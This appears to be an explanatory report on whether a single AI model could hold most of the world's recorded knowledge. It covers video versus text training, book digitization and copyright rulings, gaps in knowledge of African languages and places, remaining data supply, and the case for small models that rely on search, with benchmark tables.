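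### Gladstone's prediction that text will take a back seat

In *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text* (2026), the AI researcher Alexi Gladstone predicts that within perhaps five to ten years the most powerful multimodal systems will learn mainly from video and sound, and that text will remain a convenient way for people to use them.

Gladstone argues that knowledge passes between two modalities only when they match well, and that text and pictures match badly. He uses more than 90 words to describe a photograph of a boat between two mountainsides and still misses the exact greens of the trees and the pattern of the ripples. Video and sound, by contrast, share a timeline, so the bang of a slamming door lines up with the picture without anyone labeling it. Anyone can make more of this data by recording video. Gladstone also suspects that Veo 3 works so well partly because it learned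 pictures and sound together.

He overstates the failure of the present approach when he writes that transfer between text and images "has not been observed at all". BAGEL usually drew the right picture from a name it had only read about when it reasoned in writing first, though he is right that transfer is weak without that step. The pair he favors is largely untested, because the main experiments on interference between modalities in training left out video.

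Text also helps models learn from video. In *EgoStudy*, models trained on video with detailed descriptions of each action predicted wrist movements better than models trained on the same video with two-word labels.

The amount of data needed to learn facts from video is a bigger problem for Gladstone's prediction. At Alibaba's rate of about 640 tokens per second, an hour of video takes 2.3 million tokens, while a transcript of an hour of speech takes about 12,000. A model would process nearly 200 times as much data to learn the date of a treaty from a filmed lecture as from the transcript. But a transcript would be nearly useless for learning to fold a shirt. The prediction is therefore more plausible for robots and video generators than for a model meant mainly to hold facts that people have already written down.

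## Which knowledge reaches the training data, from scanned books to spoken languages

A model can learn the date of a treaty from a filmed lecture or from its transcript, but only if somebody recorded the lecture and the developer obtained a copy. Models lack some knowledge because nobody wrote it down or filmed it, and some because it sits in archives, paid databases and company servers that developers can't use. Books are a good first case because people have tried to count them.

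### Counting the world's books

In August 2010, Google estimated that the world had 129,864,880 books. The company wanted to scan them all and had counted them by merging the records of libraries and cataloging organizations. *Books of the world, stand up and be counted!* (Taycher, 2010) explained that Google counted editions of *Hamlet* with different forewords as separate books, so the number of distinct texts is lower. But merging catalogs misses books that no library ever cataloged, and *Google's 130M tomes (metadata only)* (The Longest Now, 2010), a Harvard blog post, pointed out that Google gave no estimate for works that had never entered a formal archive. The count also excludes the sixteen years of books published since then.

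Google said in 2019 that it had scanned more than 40 million books, a little under a third of its own count of the world's books. Other developers cannot access most of those scans.

*Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built from books that Google had scanned at Harvard Library since 2006. Google's records listed 1,075,899 volumes, and the team retrieved files for about a million of them, with 394 million pages. They released the text of the 983,004 volumes they believed to be free of copyright, a total of 242 billion tokens. Those volumes are less than 1% of the books Google counted, and their text is less than 2% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the 8-billion-parameter model in the example from Morris and colleagues.

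The collection is old as well as small. Among volumes with a usable date, 89% appeared between 1820 and 1920. A medical textbook from 1890 is a good source on how doctors treated pneumonia before antibiotics, but not on how they treat it now. Harvard also released the text for noncommercial use only, so a company can't simply add it to a product's training data.

Harvard's figures allow a rough estimate of how much text all the world's books contain. Its volumes average about 247,000 tokens each, leaving out those with no text:

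130 million books × 247,000 tokens ≈ 32 trillion tokens

That is only about twice the 15 trillion tokens in the Morris example. Companies could afford the computing to train on every cataloged book, so the obstacle is getting the books and the right to use them.

### Bought books and pirated books

Anthropic wanted to build a central library of "all the books in the world" and keep it forever, according to the *Order on Fair Use* in Bartz v. Anthropic, issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. It obtained 7 million pirated copies, according to the law firm Goodwin's (2025) summary of the facts. It also bought millions of printed books, tore off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

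Three authors sued, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on which of these steps counted as fair use, which in American law permits some copying without the owner's permission (Sookman, 2025). He found that training on the books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it put them to a very different purpose. Scanning a book that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, because the company only replaced a paper copy with a searchable digital one. Building the library from pirated copies was not fair use.

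In July 2026 another judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them.

At $3,000 a book, Google's 130 million books would cost $390 billion. If buying and scanning a used copy costs $20, which is a guess, they would cost $2.6 billion. Neither sum is realistic, because the settlement was compensation for piracy rather than the price of a license, and most old books aren't for sale. But the gap between them shows why Alsup's distinction matters to the forecast. If other courts adopt it, a rich company can lawfully train a model on nearly any book it can buy.

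### Where the law stands

Alsup's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it. On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia became the first to rule on AI training, rejecting Ross Intelligence's fair use defense. Ross had trained a legal search engine on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters adds to court opinions on its Westlaw service. The court's reasoning was still sealed the next day, when Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) appeared. Ross's product found documents but did not write text. The judges stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expect others to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

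The Ross case also shows how facts can remain available after a copyright ruling. Copyright protects wording, not facts, and anyone may copy the court opinions that the headnotes summarize, so Ross could still get the law itself with more work. Similarly, a developer that loses access to one book can often find the same facts in another, unless a fact is so rare that only one protected book records it. Court rulings against developers would therefore most reduce access to rare facts.

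The biggest pending case combines many suits against OpenAI in New York, and the defendants have asked the judge to decide it without a trial. In *AI and Copyrights* (2026), CCIA, a technology industry trade association, calls the case the most important opportunity yet to resolve the question.

Fair use depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original, so the two sides dispute whether a market for training licenses exists. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argued in a brief to the court that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. The law professor Matthew Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argued that licensing content at internet scale is impossible. Both could be right, because large publishers do sell access, but nobody could negotiate with the owner of every web page and out-of-print memoir.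 In 2024, for example, Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal with Microsoft that included an initial payment of more than $10 million.

As of 5 November, US courts had not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*).

### Seven thousand languages

People speak about 7,000 languages, and most of them have left little text for a network to learn from. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, released in 2025, handled 119 languages in writing, understood speech in 19 and spoke 10. Its successors understand speech in more languages. Alibaba reported an average word error rate of 7.2% for Qwen3.5-Omni across 60 languages, but those 60 are less than 1% of the total.

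Web collections cover more languages. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury et al., 2026) reports that modern training collections include more than 1,000 languages, about one in seven of the world's total. For many of those, the text may be little more than parts of a translated Bible and a few web pages. A few hundred languages cover the great majority of speakers, so most people can talk to a model in some language they know. But they can't assume the model has learned what people around them know.

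### Facts about Nigeria in five languages

When a model fails a question in Yorùbá, it may have misunderstood the language or not known the answer. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes with 100 questions about official population and health statistics, such as a country's fertility rate. Native speakers of four Nigerian languages wrote the questions and translated them into English. The researchers then asked the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States in all five languages. The table shows the average share of correct answers from eight models.

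| Country in the question | Asked in English | Asked in Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 49% | 28% |
| Nigeria | 20% | 11% |

In English, the models scored 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the US or UK. Asking in Yorùbá instead of English lowered scores by 22 to 24 points on American and British facts but by only 9 on Nigerian ones, because the models already knew fewer of those. In English, the three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored between 66% and 79% on the American and British questions and 28% or 29% on the Nigerian ones. Two small models adapted to African languages scored 15% and 11%.

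Afolabi and colleagues then let the models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language. Average scores moved by less than 2 points, so the models weren't failing to put a known answer into Yorùbá. The researchers' conclusion that the models lack the facts goes a little too far. On WikiProfile, strong models had many of the facts they missed in their weights, but produced them only when given a passage from the original article. Nobody has tried something similar with the models in Afolabi's study, by giving them the opening of a Nigerian survey report and asking them to continue it.

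The researchers also wrote English questions about all 54 African countries. Claude Opus 5 answered 96% correctly on culture and 98% on politics, but 26% on statistics. They attribute the low score to the statistics being public but stored in the tables of PDF reports, while training text is mostly running prose. The age of the data doesn't seem to matter, since the models did equally badly on Nigeria's 2006 census and its 2024 health survey. British and American statistics also first appear in official tables, but newspapers and websites repeat them in sentences far more often, which fits the evidence that models need many exposures to a fact.

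A single survey report supplied 81 of the test's 100 Nigerian answers, so a model's score on those questions would depend mostly on whether it had learned that report. Claude Opus 5 graded all the models' answers, including its own, and no human checked its grading.

### Local exams in 91 languages

Romanou and colleagues used a much broader set of more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. Most come from school and university exams or from tests for professional certificates and local licenses, such as driving licenses. The researchers separated the questions about particular places into those on widely documented topics, such as major historical events, and those on topics covered mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and traditional instruments.

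| Model | Widely documented regional facts | Locally documented facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79% | 63% |

The average drop is 14.5 points. Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score 25%, and a correction for guessing makes the drop larger. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random,

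score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4, so k = (score − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

The four models averaged 84% on the widely documented facts and 69% on the local ones. By this formula, they knew about 78% of the widely documented facts and 59% of the local ones, a gap of 19 points.

On some questions about particular places, the group of 23 models did no better than chance in either the original language or English. These questions made up 13.6% of the total. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares.

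GPT-5.5 labeled facts as locally documented partly by estimating whether major English reference works cover them, and human annotators agreed with 76% of its labels. A language model may tend to label facts as obscure when it hasn't learned them, which would widen the gap.

The strongest models scored 4 to 10 points higher on regional facts in the original language than in English translation. English worked best for Nigeria, whose official survey reports are in English. These results suggest that a model recalls a fact most easily in the language it learned it in, although poor translations could also have lowered the English scores. If so, developers who collect more text in Amharic or Quechua would give their models new facts as well as better fluency in those languages.

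Neither team tested Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models, and the jump on AA-Omniscience suggests that this autumn's models hold more knowledge. But AA-Omniscience draws mostly on sources from English-speaking countries, so the gain may not extend to Ghana.

### Whether sound and video have narrowed the gap

Recordings ought to help most with languages that people speak more than they write. A radio station that broadcast ten hours of talk a day in such a language for ten years, at 9,000 words an hour, would have an archive of about 330 million words. That is 7% of the length of English Wikipedia, and probably far more than all the text published in the language.

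Nobody seems to have measured whether training on sound or video has improved models' knowledge of under-represented regions. Both benchmarks use written questions, and neither compares a model trained on recordings with an otherwise identical model trained without them. Gemini 3.5 Flash, from a family that Google trains on sound and video, had the highest score in 55 of the 91 languages. Google also has an unusually large store of web text, so the lead can't be attributed to recordings.

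Alibaba trained its audio encoder on recordings that another of its models had transcribed. This method works only for languages that other model can already transcribe, so developers are least able to use radio archives for the languages that would gain most from them.

Training on more text has closed part of the gap, even without recordings. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tests what a reading teacher must know about a language, using Kiswahili as taught in Kenya and English as taught in Britain. The leading models scored above 90% in both. Cheap phones and tablets can run only small models, however, and the best model with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored 92% in English but 52% in Kiswahili.

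Large models still have trouble with languages that have less text than Kiswahili. Round-trip translation tests translate a text through a sequence of languages and back, then score how much of the original is preserved. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93 out of 100 on languages with plenty of training text and 79 on languages with little. The next-best model on the second group, from Alibaba, scored 64.

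### Secrets, private records and paid journals

Secrecy, as well as language, keeps some knowledge out of training data. Companies guard their most valuable know-how, such as the temperatures and timings a chip factory has worked out over years of failed batches. Governments classify weapons designs and intelligence. A company can train a private model on its own secrets, but it has no reason to let them into a model that its competitors use. This part of human knowledge will therefore probably stay divided among many models, even if the technical obstacles disappear.

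Private records are a much larger category. If each of 8 billion people appears in 1,000 private facts, such as appointments, test results, payments and old addresses, there are 8 trillion of these facts, far more than Wikidata holds. The figure of 1,000 is a guess. If "most recorded facts" includes private ones, the forecast fails because most of them stay out of the training data, which most people would welcome. Its supporters presumably mean knowledge that somebody intended to share.

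People with local knowledge often wouldn't mind sharing it, but nobody has asked them. A farmer knows which corner of a field floods, and a retired engineer may be the only person who remembers where the old drains run under a village. AI products could collect this knowledge, since more than a billion people now type or speak to them and some describe such things. Whether developers may train on those conversations depends on their privacy terms.

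Journal paywalls only partly keep research out of the training data. Most publishers let anyone read the abstract, which states the main result, and later reviews and textbooks repeat the important findings. Without a license, the developer misses details such as the dose given to each group of patients or the method that failed before the one that worked.

The remaining knowledge is missing because it is newer than the training data. A model whose training data ended in August 2026 can't hold the September ruling against Ross, however many weights it has.

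### How much data is left

The best-known estimate of the remaining supply comes from *Will we run out of data?* (2024), in which Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI put the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That figure allows for poor quality and for training on good text more than once. The researchers expected developers to use it all between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing at the same pace. All the books in Google's count would make up about a tenth of the 300 trillion.

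Epoch AI roughly estimated the stock of images at 300 trillion tokens and the stock of video at 1,350 trillion. The video figure depends heavily on the number of tokens counted per hour. At Alibaba's rate of 2.3 million tokens per hour, 1,350 trillion tokens is about 590 million hours. YouTube has said for years that its users upload about 500 hours of video every minute, or 263 million hours a year, so the whole stock would equal little more than two years of uploads.

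By either count, video is the largest supply left. The speech in it is the useful part for learning facts. If people talked nonstop through all of those 263 million hours, the transcripts would total about 3 trillion tokens a year, or 1% of the estimated stock of text.

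## The rival forecast of a small model that looks facts up

The supply of text and video matters much less for a model that isn't meant to store it. Some prominent people in AI think the ideal model would be small, very good at reasoning, and able to look up most facts as needed.

### Karpathy's cognitive core and Altman's tiny model

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described such a model in a post that Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* dates to 27 June 2025. The LessWrong post *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits* quotes him as writing that companies were racing to build a "cognitive core" of a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability" and would run all the time on every personal computer.

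Karpathy explained his reasons that October in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In his view, training on internet text gives a network both facts and general procedures for solving problems, and these two effects are unrelated. He would keep the procedures and remove much of the knowledge. He guessed that a billion parameters might be enough, and that in 20 years people could have a productive conversation with a model of that size, which would look up facts it didn't have.

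He argues that models are large mainly because their training text is so poor. A random page from a training set is often junk, such as a list of stock tickers, and a network needs many parameters to compress it all. Better data would allow a smaller network. He also argues that memorized knowledge hinders models. While he was writing nanochat, a small program for building a chatbot, AI coding agents kept trying to add a standard component for coordinating eight GPUs, although he had deliberately written his own replacement. He blamed their memory of how people usually write such code.

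The second argument has held up less well. Karpathy wrote in February 2026, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Developers don't seem to have made this improvement by removing knowledge from the models, since the leading models' accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose over the same period.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a similar ideal a few weeks before Karpathy's post. BigDATAwire (2025) quotes him as imagining "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", with a trillion tokens of context and access to every tool. He added that OpenAI was not about to release such a model. In Constellation Research's *OpenAI's enterprise business surging, says Altman*, he says it wouldn't matter whether the model contained the knowledge.

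A trillion tokens is about 750 billion words, so Altman's model could hold nearly all of the imaginary library of 10 million books, which has 800 billion words, in its working memory. With ordinary attention, it would make about 5 × 10²³ comparisons per layer, a trillion times as many as for a million tokens. In practice, some program would have to pick out the relevant passages first, so the design would still depend on retrieval.

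### Why reading is more reliable than remembering

Karpathy compares a model's weights to a hazy recollection of something a person read a year ago, and its context to working memory. If you ask a model about a chapter of a book, its answer will be roughly right, but it will be much better if you paste in the chapter.

Patel calculated the difference for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights can hold only about 0.07 bits per training token. When the model reads a token in its context, it stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, 35 million times as much. That ratio exaggerates the advantage because most of those kilobytes are redundant. A token from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, but that is still more than 200 times what the weights can keep, on average, from a training token.

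### Looking up one founding year

Suppose a small model is asked one of Li's rare-fact questions, such as "What year was Eliot, Maine, founded?" *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* (2026), a November paper on training search agents, describes a format for this kind of work.

1. The model writes a short assessment of what it knows and what is missing. It knows that Eliot is a town in Maine but not when it was founded.
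2. It writes a search query, such as "Eliot Maine year founded", between two markers.
3. A separate program detects the markers, sends the query to a search engine and inserts the results into the model's context. Only this program may write that part, so the model can't make up its own results.
4. The model reads the results, using attention to connect "founded" in the question with "1810" on the page. It then writes down what the evidence supports, or notes that the question is still open and searches again.
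5. It gives the answer. A chatbot would normally add a link to the page.

Many questions need several rounds of searching. To answer one question in a Google benchmark, a model must find the month of 2017 in which the European Medicines Agency gave a special status to the drug with a certain database number. The model first has to find out which drug has that number, then search for the decision by the drug's name.

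### Cost, speed, updating and traceability

In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Sean Goedecke argues that reading a brief summary from a search is several orders of magnitude cheaper than running a model big enough to know the facts. He asks why a question about your inbox should pass through weights that store the order of the kings of England. But a mixture-of-experts model avoids most of that work by using only some of its parameters at a time. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion.

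A rough calculation shows how much this matters. A network performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. If a question and its answer take 50 tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro needs

50 tokens × 2 × 49 billion ≈ 5 trillion operations

to answer from its weights. A 3-billion-parameter model that reads 8,000 tokens of search results needs

8,050 tokens × 2 × 3 billion ≈ 48 trillion operations,

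or about ten times as many. The small model does less arithmetic only if it gets by with about 800 tokens in total, which is enough for a few short extracts but not for several full web pages. The difference in price would be smaller, because companies charge less for the text a model reads than for the text it writes.

The small model's advantage is that it needs less memory. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 3 gigabytes, compared with 1,600 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Goedecke estimates that a phone would take about 30 seconds per token to run a large model, because it would have to keep moving weights in and out of its graphics chip.

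Searching also takes time, and models often search several times per question. *Knowledge-driven Reasoning for Mobile Agentic AI* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a model with too little knowledge runs long chains of searches, while too much irrelevant knowledge distracts it. Karpathy partly accepts this point, telling Patel that a model needs some basic knowledge because one that looked everything up couldn't think in its head.

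Retrieval has its clearest advantage in updating facts. The training data for Google's Gemma 4 models, released in 2026, ends in January 2025, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. A search can find a court ruling as soon as a newspaper reports it. Davidson and colleagues found that adding new facts to the weights through further training risks damaging old ones. The new facts may also fail to carry over to every modality, since the Alibaba model that learned new facts from typed questions could rarely answer the same questions when they were spoken. Correcting a web page updates the fact for every model that uses search.

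Searching also makes an answer easier to check, because a reader can open the page that a chatbot cites. When a network gives a treaty's date from memory, nobody can point to the document it learned the date from. A cited answer may still not match the page, though. One part of Google's FACTS benchmark gives models a document and checks whether their long answers stay consistent with it. The best of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 74% of the time.

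### FACTS scores from memory and with search

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested each model's memory and its use of search separately. Their 2,104 memory questions reflect what people search for, and Wikipedia contains every answer. The researchers kept only questions that five open models all got wrong without search. One question is who played the harmonica on the theme song of the television series *The Rockford Files*.

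The search test has 1,884 questions that require models to find rare facts or combine several. Human raters wrote 328 of them, and software generated the rest from Wikipedia and Google's database of facts. The researchers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. All models used the same search engine, Brave, and averaged three to five searches per question.

In the image test, models answer about 1,500 questions about pictures. An answer counts only if it includes the essential facts and contradicts nothing known about the picture. These are some of the results from December 2025, before Google and Anthropic released Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5:

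| Model | From memory | With search | About images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 84% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 64% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 75% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 78% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31% | 73% | 39% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 68% | 42% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 16% | 67% | 18% |

GPT-5 mini, OpenAI's smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, scored 40 points lower than GPT-5 when answering from memory but only 10 points lower with search. Across all 15 models, memory scores spanned 61 points and search scores spanned 24. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.5, and it falls to about 0.3 without Gemini 3 Pro, which led on both. So a model can recall little and still use a search engine well. But the two tests have different questions, so the gap between a model's scores doesn't measure how much search helped it.

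GPT-5 mini's memory score understates its knowledge because the model declined to answer 68% of the questions. That habit would be useful in a cognitive core. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast had nearly the same memory score, but GPT-5 mini answered about 16% of the questions wrong and Grok 4 Fast about 70%. If each model searched only when it was unsure, GPT-5 mini would look up most of the answers it lacked, while Grok 4 Fast would usually give a wrong answer without searching. Their search scores were almost the same, but every question in that test was meant to need a search. In ordinary use, a model has to decide when to search.

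### Humanity's Last Exam with and without search

A direct comparison requires asking the same questions with and without search. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* includes one for Humanity's Last Exam. A commenter in the online discussion *Google releases Gemma 4 open models* collected similar figures for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, though those scores may also reflect the use of other tools.

| Model | Total parameters | Without search | With search or tools |
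|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 billion | 8.7% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 19.5% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 24.3% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35 billion | 22.4% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 25.3% | 47.5% |

Search nearly doubled the score of the 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, but the model still scored lower than the larger Gemma model did without search. The two are similar in total size, so they probably store similar numbers of facts. But the smaller one uses only 3.8 billion parameters at a time, so it probably scored lower because its reasoning is weaker, which search doesn't fix.

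The Qwen models gained 22 to 25 points from tools, about three times as much as Gemma. With tools, the smallest of the three scored as well as a model more than four times its size. This supports the idea that skill in using tools can replace some stored knowledge. However, the exam's questions are public, so a search may sometimes find the answer written out. No model in the table answered half of the questions correctly.

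### What a model must know before it can search

To look something up, a model needs the right query. One FACTS image question shows a South American butterfly of the genus *Racta*. A model correctly placed it in the skipper family but assigned it to the genus *Thymelicus* and described where those butterflies live in Europe. If this model had searched for *Thymelicus*, it would have found reliable pages about the wrong butterfly. A search by image might help, but the model would still have to tell similar butterflies apart.

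A model also has to judge what the search returns. *SearchGym* (2026) trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model. One read short extracts and chose which pages to open, while the other automatically received the full text of every page it found. With four attempts per question, the first solved 42.7% of the questions on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and the second solved 35.9%. The model has to learn to choose pages, and this skill probably depends on some knowledge of the subject.

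*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) separates these failures by giving a model the same question four times, first with no help, then with the concepts it needs, then with only the relevant documents, and finally with those documents mixed with distracting ones. The gap between the first two scores measures missing knowledge. If the model does worse with the documents than with the concepts, it failed to extract what it needed, and if it does worse again with the distracting documents, it couldn't ignore them. Karpathy's core could lack much of the knowledge, but it would have to be good at extracting what it needs from documents and ignoring distracting ones.

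### Can reasoning be separated from knowledge?

The harder objection is that reasoning may depend on knowing many things. Goedecke notes that people learn methods from concrete examples, so removing the examples from a model's knowledge might remove the method too. He also cites Anthropic research in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a larger model also had patterns for broader concepts such as "animal" and "pet". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, argues that an equally clever version of himself who knew far less would in effect be "kind of dumb".

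*VibeThinker-3B* (2026), a June report on a model with 3 billion parameters, is good evidence against that view in some fields. The model performed about as well as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on difficult mathematics and programming tests. The report proposes that reasoning with checkable answers compresses into few parameters, while broad knowledge needs a large model. Li's finding that rare facts resist compression fits the claim about knowledge. But competition mathematics requires few facts, and the model was not trained to use tools, so these results don't show that it could look up the facts it lacks.

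The Chinese startup Nextie has tried to build a more general version, a 4-billion-parameter "cognitive model". 量子位's *仅4B大小可端侧部署！卡帕西预言的"认知模型"被国产做出来了* (2026), an enthusiastic article in the Chinese technology press, reports that the model matches GPT-5.4 and presents it as the realization of Karpathy's idea.

An ideal experiment would train two models to reason equally well, give only one a large store of facts, and let both use search. *MemoReason* (September 2026), a benchmark, comes close to this by changing how familiar the documents are instead of changing the model. It pairs questions about real documents with questions about invented documents that have the same structure and require the same reasoning steps. Models were up to 15.7% less accurate on the invented documents, although those documents contained all the information they needed.

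One possible explanation is that background knowledge helps a model reason about what it reads, which would be a problem for a core with little of it. Another is that the models' existing knowledge interfered with the invented facts, which would support Karpathy's view. The models rarely gave the real document's answer by mistake, which makes simple interference less likely, but the cause is unknown.

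A model can also get reasoning methods from outside its weights. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) gave models worked procedures from a searchable collection while they solved problems. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 76% with the procedures and 55% without them. An 8-billion-parameter model gained only two points, and both gained three points or less on graduate-level science questions. Small models can therefore look up some of the methods they need, but the benefit varies a lot between models and subjects.

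### Why companies still build large models

The largest open models in the Gemma report have between 744 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, so their developers still consider size worth paying for. The report also shows how little ordinary users may notice the difference. On Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Gemma 4 31B had a rating of 1451 in June 2026, against 1456 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is about 50 times larger. The usual formula for such ratings turns a difference d into a chance of winning:

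chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

A 5-point lead means DeepSeek would win about 51% of votes against Gemma. Claude Fable 5, which had the highest rating at 1508, would win about 58%. But many Arena questions are probably easy for all three models. Goedecke notes that small models now outperform GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, yet people still prefer larger models because they give better results.

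Small models also depend on large ones. Karpathy expects developers to make a core by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a bigger one. In ordinary training, a network learns only from the actual next token in a text. If the text says that one plus one is two, the network receives the same penalty for predicting "sausage" as for predicting "5". A large model instead gives a probability for every possible next token, so the small model also learns which wrong answers are nearly right. So a company that sells a small core would probably still have to train a large model first.

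### Does a model with search count as one system?

Retrieval can reach some knowledge that training misses. A hospital can connect a model to its own records without training the model on them, and a search could find the Nigerian survey reports whose figures models failed to recall. Training can also draw on text that a public search engine can't return, since many of the printed books that Anthropic scanned are probably not online in full.

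Users see one system either way. A chatbot that finds Eliot's founding year on the web is as useful to a local historian as one that remembers it, and the historian can check the page. But the forecast is about what one network holds. If search access counted as holding knowledge, a network with a billion parameters would already hold nearly everything on the web, and the forecast would no longer distinguish a universal model from a good search engine with a chatbot attached.

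The large memory language models of Zhao and colleagues are a borderline case, because the developers built the database and trained the network to depend on it. A company could sell the two as one file that works offline, and users would have no reason to care which part held a fact. Even so, the database would be part of the system around the model rather than the model itself.
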